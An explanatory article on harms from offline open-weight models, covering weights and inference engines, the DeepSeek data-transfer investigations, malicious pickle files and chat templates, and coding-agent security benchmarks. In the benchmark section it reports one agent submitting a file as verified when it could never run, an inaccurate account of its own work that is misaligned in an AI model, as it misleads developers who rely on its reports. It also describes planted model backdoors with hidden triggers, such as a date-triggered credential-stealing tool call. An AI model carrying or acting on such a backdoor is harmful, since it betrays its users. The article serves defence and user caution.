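# How an AI model running offline can still harm its users

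## How an offline model runs and how its output takes effect

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training the model on large amounts of writing and computer code. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, even without the training data or code. A user who runs such a model on their own hardware is self-hosting it, and the model is offline if neither it nor the software that runs it has a network connection.

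People work offline for ordinary reasons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions sensitive data that must stay on particular premises and places with unreliable internet. A model with no connection can still cause harm, even though it can't send anything out or take orders from outside, because people and programs act on what it writes. A harm channel is any route by which the model's output leads to damage through those people or programs.

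### What a weights file contains

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, describes weights as the numerical parameters that determine the contents of a model's output. Karpathy's *microgpt*, a complete working language model in 200 lines of Python code, has 4,192 weights. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 1.6 billion, and large current models have hundreds of billions.

On disk, an offline model is just a big file. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 27 billion weights. The full version takes up 55.6 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per weight. Willison used a 16.8-gigabyte version, small enough for a good laptop, that stores each weight less precisely, in about five bits.

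Safetensors is a common format for these files. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, such a file holds a short header followed by raw numerical data, and loading it cannot run arbitrary code. Loading a file in the older pickle format can run such code, so a malicious pickle file can harm users regardless of what the model writes.

Users can learn little about a model's behaviour from a clean file format, though. They can confirm that they have the publisher's file by comparing its checksum, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. But Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious model is no evidence that the model is benign.

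### From prompt to answer

The file does nothing until a program loads it. That program is the inference engine; llama.cpp and LM Studio are two that people run at home. The engine first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. It then combines those numbers with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, and ends up with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary may hold about 100,000 tokens. The engine converts the scores into probabilities with a standard formula:

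$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature setting. If only three tokens could come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the top token's probability rises to about 87%, so the output becomes more predictable. The engine picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. Commercial chatbots add a lot of engineering for speed and scale, but Karpathy describes their core loop as the same.

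Nothing in this calculation can open a file or a network connection. Karpathy's script does contain a network request, which downloads a list of names for training if the list is missing from the disk, but that request is in the ordinary Python code around the model. The function that represents the model takes in numbers and returns 27 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. Changing the model's 4,192 weights would change those scores but could not make the function fetch a web page.

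This argument applies only to the model's arithmetic. The inference engine is normal software that has to open files to work and may well have network features. If a local installation contacts the internet, the likely source is the engine or the programs around it.

### One request, followed to its effect

Suppose a developer asks an offline model to write a login page for a website. The model's code works, but it contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The code builds a database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types as a user name, so a visitor who types a fragment of a database command instead of a name can make the database run it.

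1. The developer types the request. The engine runs its loop and displays several hundred lines of code. So far the only result is text on a screen.
2. The developer reads the code, or skims it, and pastes it into a project. This is the first point at which a person acts on the output.
3. The developer starts the project to try it out. Now a program acts: the computer executes the code, with whatever permissions the developer's account has.
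4. The developer, or an automatic release system, copies the project to a public web server.
5. Visitors type in their passwords. One of them is an attacker, who enters a database command, and the server carries it out.

The damage in step 5 happens on a computer where the model has never run. The developer could have deleted the weights after step 2 without changing the outcome. The damage also depends on every earlier step. A careful reading in step 2 or a security test before step 4 would prevent it, and a page that never leaves a closed internal network has far fewer potential attackers.

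Some harm can come sooner, at step 3. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, an essay by a programmer who built a deliberately compromised coding model, notes that malicious code may take effect when a developer tests it locally, before any colleague has reviewed it. On an offline machine, such code could still damage local files but could not send them anywhere.

### When a program takes the developer's place

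In the login example, a person copies the text from the model into the project, but software increasingly does this. An agent is a model that works in a loop, requesting actions and receiving the results as new input. Each request, known as a tool call, is structured output that names an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and supplies the details. The harness is the software that offers tools to the model and carries out its tool calls.

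"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models. The model emits a request, other code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the same division for models in general, including open-weight ones. Tanveer points out that even a correctly formatted tool call is only text. A harness may reject it, ask the user for permission, or carry it out at once, so the number of harmful requests counted in a study may differ from the number of harmful actions.

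An agent can also report an action it didn't complete. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* observes, an agent's closing message may say that it has booked a flight, but the flight is booked only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Someone who wants to know what an agent did has to check the files and systems it worked on.

None of this requires a large company's servers. In August 2026, Willison connected a 17-gigabyte open-weight model to a coding harness called Pi (*Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, 2026). Asked how user authentication worked in an existing project, the agent opened a series of files and gave an answer that Willison judged very solid. Given a second task, it wrote and tested a conversion program. The harness had taken over steps 2 and 3 of the login example, which is when a person would have looked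 at the code before running it.

### Hosted, self-hosted and offline

A hosted model runs on a company's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company receives users' prompts and can store them. Whether that is acceptable depends more on the company than on the model's weights. The company can also watch for misuse, correct a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

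Users can run a self-hosted model on a connected machine without sharing data with the developer, which NTIA considers important in fields such as healthcare and finance. The developer cannot see what users do or take the weights back. However, the engine may still use the machine's connection, and so may an agent's harness, for instance to search the web or install someone else's code.

Taking the same self-hosted model offline closes that connection. Data can no longer leave over the network, and new instructions and corrections can no longer arrive that way. A flawed copy therefore keeps its flaws until somebody replaces the model file.

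The word "offline" therefore describes an installation, not the model or the places where its output ends up. The same file of weights can serve in all three settings. In one of Willison's tests, the model ran offline on a laptop and wrote a web page that draws labelled boxes on photographs. The user starts by entering the web address of an image, and the page would normally run in a browser with an internet connection.

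Some developers already work this way. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, reported using a local model almost daily for small tasks at ggml-org, his software organisation. He starts the harness with an "offline" option. Such work is meant for software that other people will run on machines whose network settings the developer does not control.

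### Error, learned bias and planting

A flawed login page can have quite different origins, and the evidence for each looks different.

The most common cause of harm is presumably plain error. The engine picks tokens that are likely given the training data, and likely text may be wrong. Karpathy compares a chatbot's hallucinations, the false statements it makes confidently, to the name "karia" that the tiny model invented. Both are plausible completions that happen not to be real. Errors in code can be easy to spot. When Willison turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and asked for the photograph tool again, the new version put the boxes in the wrong place. A vulnerable login page is harder to spot because it looks and works as it should.

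Learned bias is a consistent tilt that a model acquires in training. It may come from the mix of documents or from the kinds of answer the developer later rewarded, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Willison has for years tested new models by asking each to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and he worries, half-seriously, that the published pelican material is now training models to draw pelicans unprompted. Similarly, a model whose training data was full of old tutorials could favour an outdated way of storing passwords.

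Deliberate planting means someone arranged for the harmful output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" for attacks in which an adversary interferes with training by inserting malicious data or changing the training process. An attacker can also take a finished open-weight model, alter its weights and publish the result.

Planted behaviour is most useful to an attacker if ordinary testing misses it. A hidden behaviour is one that a model shows only under certain conditions and that its users do not know about. The condition that sets it off is the trigger, and a hidden behaviour with a deliberately planted trigger is a model backdoor. NIST says that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would notice. A trigger can still look ordinary. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers trained an agent to add a tool call that steals credentials only when the date in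 its instructions fell in 2026. A tester using the real date in 2025 would have missed the behaviour, but a user doing the same in 2026 would have met the trigger in every session. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a trigger that the agent infers from its situation, which leaves no fixed phrase to search for.

Intruders usually control compromised systems by communicating with them, which MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, calls command and control. A backdoor in a model's weights can work without this communication because the weights contain both the condition that triggers it and the response. Without a link to the model, however, the backdoor's author cannot adjust the plan or learn whether it succeeded.

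It is hard to tell from a single output whether a fault is an error, a bias or something planted. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* says of its own backdoored model that a tester who finds a suspicious line of code may be looking at an attack or a hallucination. Comparing many outputs helps somewhat. A model that favours one option across thousands of varied prompts is biased, and a model whose code gets worse only when a certain phrase is present has some kind of conditional behaviour. But the phrase may have acquired its effect by accident in training. Showing that someone planted it takes evidence from outside the model, such as training records or a confession.

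Some cases also fall between learned bias and planting, because a developer may deliberately and openly reward certain answers. The origin of the flaw makes no difference to the owner of the login page once an attack happens, but it matters a good deal for prevention. Reviewers can look for common types of error, and comparing answers across many prompts can reveal a bias, but a test for a backdoor may find nothing unless the tester happens to supply the trigger.

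## The DeepSeek app and the DeepSeek weights: when data leaves the machine

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model in January 2025. Millions of people used it as a chatbot through a phone app or website, with the model running on the company's servers. DeepSeek also published the weights under a licence that lets anyone download them and run them elsewhere. Regulators soon objected that the chatbot was sending users' data to China. Some people also feared that a copy downloaded to their own computer would "phone home", or contact DeepSeek without telling them.

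### What the app and the website sent

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, asking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data the company collected and whether it kept them in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had removed its app from the Italian stores and that European data protection law did not apply to it. The Garante's decision, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), noted that the website still worked and that registered users could still log in. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It based its finding that the data were in China on DeepSeek's privacy policy, not on measurements of network traffic.

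A privacy policy is weak evidence of what software does. In its policy, DeepSeek said it collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms". *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that when South Korea's regulator asked about this, DeepSeek said it had written the passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data.

The Korean inquiry also found transfers that the policy had left out. After launching in South Korea on 15 January, DeepSeek sent personal data to several companies in China and the United States without telling users or asking for their consent. One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received users' device and network details and the full text of their prompts. Volcano is an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, although DeepSeek described the two as separate legal entities, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek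 ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek said the transfers were for cloud services, security and interface design. The regulator saw no need to send whole prompts for those purposes, and DeepSeek blocked new transfers from 10 April. The regulator also recommended that DeepSeek immediately delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

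NowSecure (2025), a company that sells app testing, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and listed the addresses it contacted. These included DeepSeek's chat service and Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform. The app had switched off an iPhone safeguard against unencrypted connections, and it sent some registration and device data unencrypted, so anyone on the same network could read it. It also processed the phone's name, which on many iPhones contains the owner's name. NowSecure acknowledged that many other apps collect similar data.

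The data's final destination was harder to establish. One Volcengine address appeared to be in the United States and belonged to an American telecommunications company, but this does not rule out access from China. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the testers could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting ByteDance's cloud or sharing data with ByteDance more widely.

Tau (2025), in *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, described disguised code in the website's login page with links to computers owned by China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States. Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, discovered the code, and two academic experts confirmed the link. None of them saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule this out for other users. In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB reported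 in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* that, according to available information, user data do reach servers of China Mobile and Huawei. The agency drew partly on classified information from foreign partners, so outsiders cannot fully check its evidence.

There is much less doubt that the DeepSeek app sends users' data to China. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) listed text entries, chat histories and uploaded files among the data that DeepSeek stores on servers there, and called the transfer unlawful. The commissioner notified Apple and Google, which decided not to block the app. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis disputes the legal argument, because under European guidance a foreign company that collects data directly from a user is not making a "transfer". But the paper also describes a prompt typed in Berlin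 as going straight to a server in China.

Once the data are on a server, the company can lose control of them. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported the problem.

### Why the findings do not carry over to the weights

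The app has to send prompts to a server because the phone does not contain the model. A user who runs the weights at home has the model on the machine, so the engine can calculate the answer there. This requires no DeepSeek account, and no chat log accumulates in the company's database. NowSecure tested an iPhone app, Feroot tested a login page, and Wiz found a badly configured database, none of which comes with the weights.

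Some of DeepSeek's critics distinguished between the app and the weights. NowSecure urged companies to delete the app and named self-hosting as an alternative, but cautioned that censorship built into the model would remain. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open-source models from its warning if they run locally, they cannot communicate with servers that DeepSeek uses, and their "entire source code" is open to analysis. The source code condition is hard to apply to an open-weight model, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. The communication condition is more practical, because users can enforce it themselves.

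Users need to know which product they have. NÚKIB points out that other companies' products can use DeepSeek's servers through its programming interface, and that users may not be able to tell. A desktop program might list downloaded and hosted models in the same menu. If the user picks a hosted one, the prompt leaves the machine even though the chat window looks the same. Other companies, such as Microsoft, also host copies of R1. Prompts to those copies go to the host and not necessarily to DeepSeek.

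### The stronger form of the fear

A week after the Czech warning, Masaryk University's security team published *Warning* (2025), which repeated the exemption for local models but added that "even a local model can send HTTP requests" unless someone blocks them. HTTP requests are the messages that browsers and apps use to contact web servers. The team gave no example or test result.

The weights cannot open a connection, so the claim is wrong about them if taken literally. But people also install an engine to run the weights, usually a chat window, and often other files from the same download. If an attacker gets code into any of these, it runs with the user's permissions. On a connected machine, it could copy documents, record prompts and send both away without using the model.

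This version of the fear is reasonable, but it is a fear of ordinary malicious software, which need not come from the original developer. Anyone can alter a popular model's package and upload it again under a similar name.

### Files that run code when loaded

The oldest route for such an attack is a weights file saved in an unsafe format such as pickle, the Python programming language's general-purpose way of saving objects to disk. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can tell Python to call a function. This is convenient for saving complicated objects, but the function could also be one that runs a system command. A malicious file can therefore run commands while it is loading, before the user has typed a prompt. It can then load a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

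A safetensors file has no such instructions, but a file that holds only data can still hide malicious software. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which malicious software was hidden in the least significant digits of a model's weights while the model still worked normally. The hidden software does nothing unless another program extracts and runs it, so the attacker would already need code on the machine.

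Most open-weight models are on model hubs, websites where anyone can publish them, and Hugging Face runs the largest. Christakis reports that Protect AI, a security company, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights there but did find unsafe variants that other people had made by training the model further. Some could run arbitrary code when loaded, and others had structures that the researchers considered suspicious. Christakis does not say how many unsafe variants there were, only that a search for "deepseek-r1" returned more than 1,000 derivative models, so the share that is malicious is unclear. The ability to run code does not prove an attack, since a careless author may have chosen the format for convenience.

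According to Fogel and colleagues, the automatic scanners on major hubs concentrate on unsafe loading, as with pickle, and pay less attention to the rest of the package. In April 2026 they counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, a format that packs everything needed to run a model into one file. GGUF is popular for the compressed versions that fit on home computers. Developers typically release only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed files, so someone who runs "DeepSeek" on a laptop may well have a file that DeepSeek never handled.

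### Code beside the weights and in the engine

Clean weights in a safe format can still come with Python code. When a model has an unusual internal design, its repository, the online folder that holds its files, may include a program that describes how to combine the weights. Loading software may require the user to permit this explicitly, with a setting called `trust_remote_code`. According to Christakis, HiddenLayer, another security company, observed that the official R1 configuration required this setting. This is not evidence of wrongdoing by DeepSeek, but users who agreed let the repository run Python code on their machines, and probably few of them read it first. The code could also change in a later version, which would then need its own review.

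A downloaded package may also include a chat template, a small program that formats each prompt. A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, and the template marks which parts came from the user and which from the model, using the layout the model learned in training. If the layout is wrong, the model's answers can get worse or fail altogether. GGUF files store the template with the weights. It is usually written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and the engine runs it on every prompt the user sends.

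Running a stranger's program safely is difficult. In 2024 researchers disclosed a vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use the llama.cpp engine. The package ran chat templates without a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. A malicious template could therefore run commands on the user's machine, even though the file was not a pickle and the weights were ordinary numbers. Sandboxing prevents this, but Fogel and colleagues showed that an altered template can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

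An engine or an agent's harness can also make network connections without being attacked. The engine might check for updates, download a missing file, or send its maker automatic reports about usage or errors, known as telemetry. These reports don't necessarily contain prompts, but a user who handles medical records, for example, would want to know about them.

Malicious code on an offline machine can damage files, but it can't send them out until the machine reconnects to a network. If the code has installed a program that stores prompts, that program can send the prompts at that point. The weights can't store prompts, because the engine reads the weights without changing them. The chat window may keep a history, but that history is an ordinary file on the disk.

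### What a user can check

The file format is the easiest thing to check. Names ending in `.safetensors` or `.gguf` indicate formats that don't rely on pickle. Names ending in `.pkl`, `.pt` or `.pth` usually indicate pickle, and `.bin` often does. A file can be misnamed, so it is safer to set the loading software to refuse pickle altogether. The user should also look for Python files in the download and for any request to turn on `trust_remote_code`. If the model needs that setting, the user can either read the code or find an engine that supports the model without it.

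The user can next check the file's hash, the checksum described earlier, which is commonly computed with SHA-256. If it doesn't match the publisher's value, the file is damaged or somebody has changed it. For a GGUF file, the hash covers the chat template as well as the weights. If a volunteer made the file, the original developer has no matching hash, so a match shows only that the download is the same as the volunteer's upload. A cautious user can make the compressed file from the official weights, or at least compare the template with the developer's own.

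Users can quickly check whether a model is running locally by disconnecting the machine from the internet and asking the model a question. If it answers, it is running locally. If the program shows a connection error instead, the user may have been using a hosted model, or the software may need a connection for something else, such as checking a licence.

This test does not show whether the software would have connected to an outside server if it could. To find out, the user can leave the network on, set a firewall to block outgoing connections from the engine and the programs around it, and log the attempts. The log should cover installation, loading and several conversations. Some entries will be harmless, because many chat windows reach the engine through an address (usually 127.0.0.1) whose traffic never leaves the computer. An attempt to reach an outside address needs an explanation,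 which the program's documentation may supply. The address may not identify the final recipient, as NowSecure found with Volcengine.

Masaryk University suggests blocking connections with network rules or with DNS filters, which stop a program from looking up the numerical address behind a website's name. Network rules are stronger because a program that already has the address can skip the lookup. An empty log covers only the test period, and malicious code could wait longer than that, so it is safer for someone with sensitive data to keep the block in place permanently.

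## The Last Secure Code Benchmark: how often coding agents write vulnerable code

A firewall can keep a user's data on the machine, but it can't stop a model from writing vulnerable code, like the login page in the earlier example. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., October 2026), by researchers from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, tested how often coding agents make such mistakes. It gave six agents 450 programming tasks. Depending on the model, the agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but it both worked and withstood attack on only 16.4% to 25.1%.

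The test imitates vibe coding, in which a person tells an agent what a program should do and accepts the code without reading it closely.

### How the test works

The benchmark has 150 scenarios, each based on a software project with a known vulnerability. Of these, 115 come from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of flaws in specific products. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from vulnerabilities in their own companies' code. The scenarios span seven programming languages and 24 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of such types.

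The researchers cut the vulnerable part out of each project and asked the agent to write it again. They did this at three sizes, for a total of 450 tasks. In a function task, the agent fills in one or more missing functions, with a median of 94 missing lines. In a file task, it rewrites whole files, with a median of 480 lines. In a repository task, it rebuilds a large part of the project, or all of it if the project is small, with a median of 2,480 lines.

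The agent gets a specification of what the code must do, with nothing in it about security. It can build and run the project, but it can't see the tests that decide its score. When it stops, the grading software copies its files to a clean environment, starts the program and runs two sets of tests. The functional tests check that the program does its job. The security tests attack the running program from outside and check whether the attacks succeed.

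A task counts as a success only if the code passes both sets of tests. Security tests alone would be a poor measure, because a program that does nothing is very hard to attack. The researchers checked that each project passes both sets with its official fix, so every task has a solution. They also made sure that the security tests depend on what a program does, not on the text of its code. Some older tests for the same vulnerabilities had passed vulnerable code if it contained the right comment.

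The researchers gave the agents no network access, to stop them from looking up answers. The setup was not fully offline, unlike the installation described earlier, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol must have run on their companies' servers. But no agent could copy a flawed example from a website or install a bad package during the task, so the flaws came from the models and the files available to them.

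### One task: the mount service

One of the Java scenarios is a platform that mounts disks for its users, which means attaching each disk to a folder so that programs can use its files. The platform stores details about each disk, including a source path and a target path, and runs the operating system's `mount` command with them. The original code allowed command injection, which means an attacker could add their own commands.

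For the file task, the agents received a 322-line specification of the missing file. It gave the form of the command, `mount -t <fsType> -o <options> <sourcePath> <targetPath>`, but did not specify how the program should run it. A programmer can join the pieces into one line of text and pass it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The programmer can also skip the shell and pass the pieces to `mount` as a list. Both methods give the same result with ordinary paths.

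Suppose an attacker stores `/data; echo hacked` as the target path. In a shell, a semicolon ends one command and starts another, so the shell mounts the disk at `/data` and then runs `echo hacked`. That command only prints a word, but a real attacker would choose a harmful one. If the program passes a list instead, no shell interprets the semicolon, and `mount` receives the whole string as one path.

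Claude Fable 5 wrote 154 lines in about ten minutes. It chose the list and explained, without being asked, that this would prevent injected commands. GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also chose the list. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 built a line of text for the shell, which left their versions open to injected commands. All six versions passed the 12 functional tests, so a developer who tried the two vulnerable ones with normal disks would have noticed nothing wrong.

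The agents did unusually well on this task, but all six wrote vulnerable code for one based on LocalAI, a program that people use to run models on their own hardware. They had to write code that fetches a file from an address the user supplies. Every agent's code would also read files from anywhere on the server's disk and return them to the user. The official fix allows only files in the folder that holds the models, but the specification did not mention that restriction, and no agent added it.

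### What the six agents achieved

| Model | Code works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Works and is secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
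| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

The last column gives the share of the 150 scenarios in which an agent succeeded at the function, file and repository tasks alike. This share is low even for the best agent, so an agent that avoids a flaw once may well write it the next time. Some of this inconsistency may be luck, because each agent had only one attempt at each task.

Models did not consistently write less secure code on larger tasks. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's code that both worked and was secure rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, mainly because more of its code didn't work.

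The type of flaw made a bigger difference. The agents produced working and secure code in 34% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, but in less than 1% where the danger was revealing information to the wrong person.

Agents can test their own code, but in at least one case this did not help with security. Kimi-K3 had to write a feature that imports configuration files. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they exposed, but all 33 used harmless files. The hidden security tests uploaded malicious files, and every attack worked.

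In the same task, the project's build tool failed because it couldn't download third-party code without a network connection. Kimi-K3 and Claude Fable 5 found copies of that code on the disk and used those. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attributed the failure to the network, reread its file and submitted it as verified. The file called a function that doesn't exist, so it could never have run. A developer who works offline could easily run into this problem, and should not rely on an agent's claim that a failed build is harmless.

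The Last Secure Code Benchmark also reports a rerun of four of the models with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional. GPT-5.6-Sol produced secure, working code in 46.2% of tasks, up from 24.7%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 rose to about 38%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one percentage point. The added sentence had little effect on how often the code worked, so there seems to be no reason to leave it out. Even with it, most tasks ended without secure, working code.

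Another possible remedy is to have a second model review the code. At least one of the six agents succeeded on 198 of the 450 tasks, and none succeeded on the other 252. Claude Fable 5 alone succeeded on 113. Choosing among the agents' answers could therefore succeed on at most 198 tasks, and only if the user knew which agent had got each task right.

### Open-weight and closed models

Two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, came first and second. The last three places went to GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, which come from Chinese companies that usually publish their models' weights. Qwen3.8-Max placed between the two groups. Alibaba publishes many smaller Qwen models but has tended to keep the "Max" versions closed.

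The gap is small, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low score comes largely from code that doesn't work. Wu and colleagues also compared the agents on the 271 tasks where all six produced working code. The two closed models wrote secure code 27.7% of the time on these tasks, compared with 25.1% for GLM-5.3, 24.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17.3% for Kimi-K3. With so few tasks, chance could account for a difference of two or three points, so only Kimi-K3 is clearly behind. Claude Fable 5 might have scored a little higher if Anthropic's safety filter hadn't blocked some of its attempts.

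A user who switches from a leading closed model to a large open-weight one therefore gives up some security, but on these tasks the difference between the two models is much smaller than the amount by which either falls short of fully secure code. All six models are much too large for an ordinary laptop, so the results may not apply to the small, compressed models that many people run offline.

### Why three quarters of AI-written code is not vulnerable

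Every task in the benchmark involves a part of a program where somebody has already made a security mistake. A lot of ordinary code, such as a function that sorts a list or formats a date, gives a programmer little opportunity to make one, so these results are not a rate for all AI-written code.

The researchers also deliberately chose hard cases. They started with 1,177 public vulnerabilities and kept the 536 that suited the design. They scored the difficulty of each by averaging three percentile ranks: how many files the official fix changes, how many lines it changes, and how large the project is. They then took the hardest ones in each language while making sure to include every type of flaw.

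Most of the projects are public, so the agents may also have remembered some of the original code, including the flaw. An agent cannot remember code from a new project, although it can repeat a common insecure pattern in any project.

On the other hand, the security tests check only for the flaw that the scenario is about. Code that passes may have other flaws, so the share of these programs that an attacker could exploit may be higher than the results suggest.

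Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the benchmark and was also evaluated on it. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave the model an advantage, since it ranked in the middle. The five experts also reviewed all the tests and specifications.

### Veracode's shorter tasks

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has run a simpler test since 2025. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, covers 80 short tasks, five for each combination of four types of flaw and four programming languages. Each task is a function with a gap, where a comment describes what the missing code should do. Every gap can be filled in a safe way or an unsafe way. As in the larger benchmark, the prompt doesn't mention security.

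The model fills the gap in one attempt, without a harness, so it can't look at other files or test its work. Veracode then runs its own scanner, which searches the code for the flaw without running it. The 11 newest models filled the gap safely 56% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%, and the weakest model scored 50%. Veracode has tested more than 100 models over the years, and the average has stayed close to 55%. But Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found that some GPT-5 models that reason step by step reached 70% to 72%.

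For models that people can run at home, the July report is more informative than the larger benchmark. Models with fewer than 20 billion weights averaged 51%, and models with more than 100 billion averaged 53%. Among the newest models, the open-weight Kimi-K2.6 (57%) and Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5 (53%) did better than some closed models. On short tasks, then, a small or open-weight model seems to write code nearly as secure as a large or closed model does.

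Newer results are somewhat better. In late October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. That is one point above the 72% that Veracode's July report gives for GPT-5 Mini the year before, although the October announcement put the previous high at 68%.

The average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July. Adding stronger models could raise the average even if no existing model improved. Vonk also found that the October averages for the four types of flaw come to about 50% when combined, well below 62%.

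The July report has a similar mismatch. General-purpose models averaged 52% there and specialised coding models 51%, so no mix of the two could average 56%. Both mismatches probably arise because the breakdowns cover all the models Veracode has ever tested, while the headline covers only the latest group. If so, the newest models have improved by more than the breakdowns show. The October breakdown by size, which Vonk gives as 55% for large models and 51% for small ones, would then also understate how far ahead the newest large models are.

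Veracode has a commercial interest in these results, since companies worried about AI-written code may buy its scanner. This is a reason to be careful with its advice, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The larger benchmark comes from people who sell models, not scanners, and it gave worse results.

### Why the rates differ so much

*VibeGuard* (2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in 2021 and found vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive scenarios. Veracode's latest figure is 38%, and Wu and colleagues' figures imply that at least 72% of working programs were vulnerable. The three tests measure different things, so these figures don't show that models have become worse or stood still since 2021.

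The amount of code strongly affects how often it is vulnerable, because a longer program has more places for a flaw. The Copilot study's programs averaged about 20 lines, while Wu and colleagues' repository tasks average over 4,000. The longer programs also have to withstand every attack in their security tests, typically about five, while Veracode checks for one flaw in one function.

The results also depend on how the code is checked. A scanner looks for suspicious patterns, so it can flag safe code and miss flaws that depend on how several parts of a program interact. Veracode chose types of flaw that its scanner detects reliably, which reduces errors but leaves out much of what can go wrong. A successful attack on a running program proves that a flaw is real, but this method finds only the flaws that the testers thought to test for.

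Studies of everyday code give much lower rates, because they don't select for risky code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 files that programmers had credited to an AI tool on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Python had the highest rate, with at least one detectable flaw in 12.1% of files. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied people's work with coding agents and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of vibe-coded changes.

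A rate per line can be turned into a rate per program with some simple arithmetic. If flaws turn up independently at a constant rate $r$ per line, the chance that a program of $n$ lines contains at least one is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rn}$$

At 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, a 20-line function has about a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and a 4,000-line program has about an 85% chance. These figures are rough because real flaws cluster, but they show how "1% of functions" and "85% of programs" could both describe the same code. Models fail about 40% of Veracode's short functions, far more than 1%, which shows how unusual those test tasks are.

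For someone using an offline model, the low rates are a better guide to typical code, and the high rates are a better guide to code that handles passwords, uploaded files or anything else an attacker can reach.

### How much reaches published software

As with the login page, a developer may catch a vulnerability before release. According to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), the evidence on whether AI assistance makes finished software less secure is mixed. But developers may not review the code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites research in which developers trusted AI-written code too much and rated it more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

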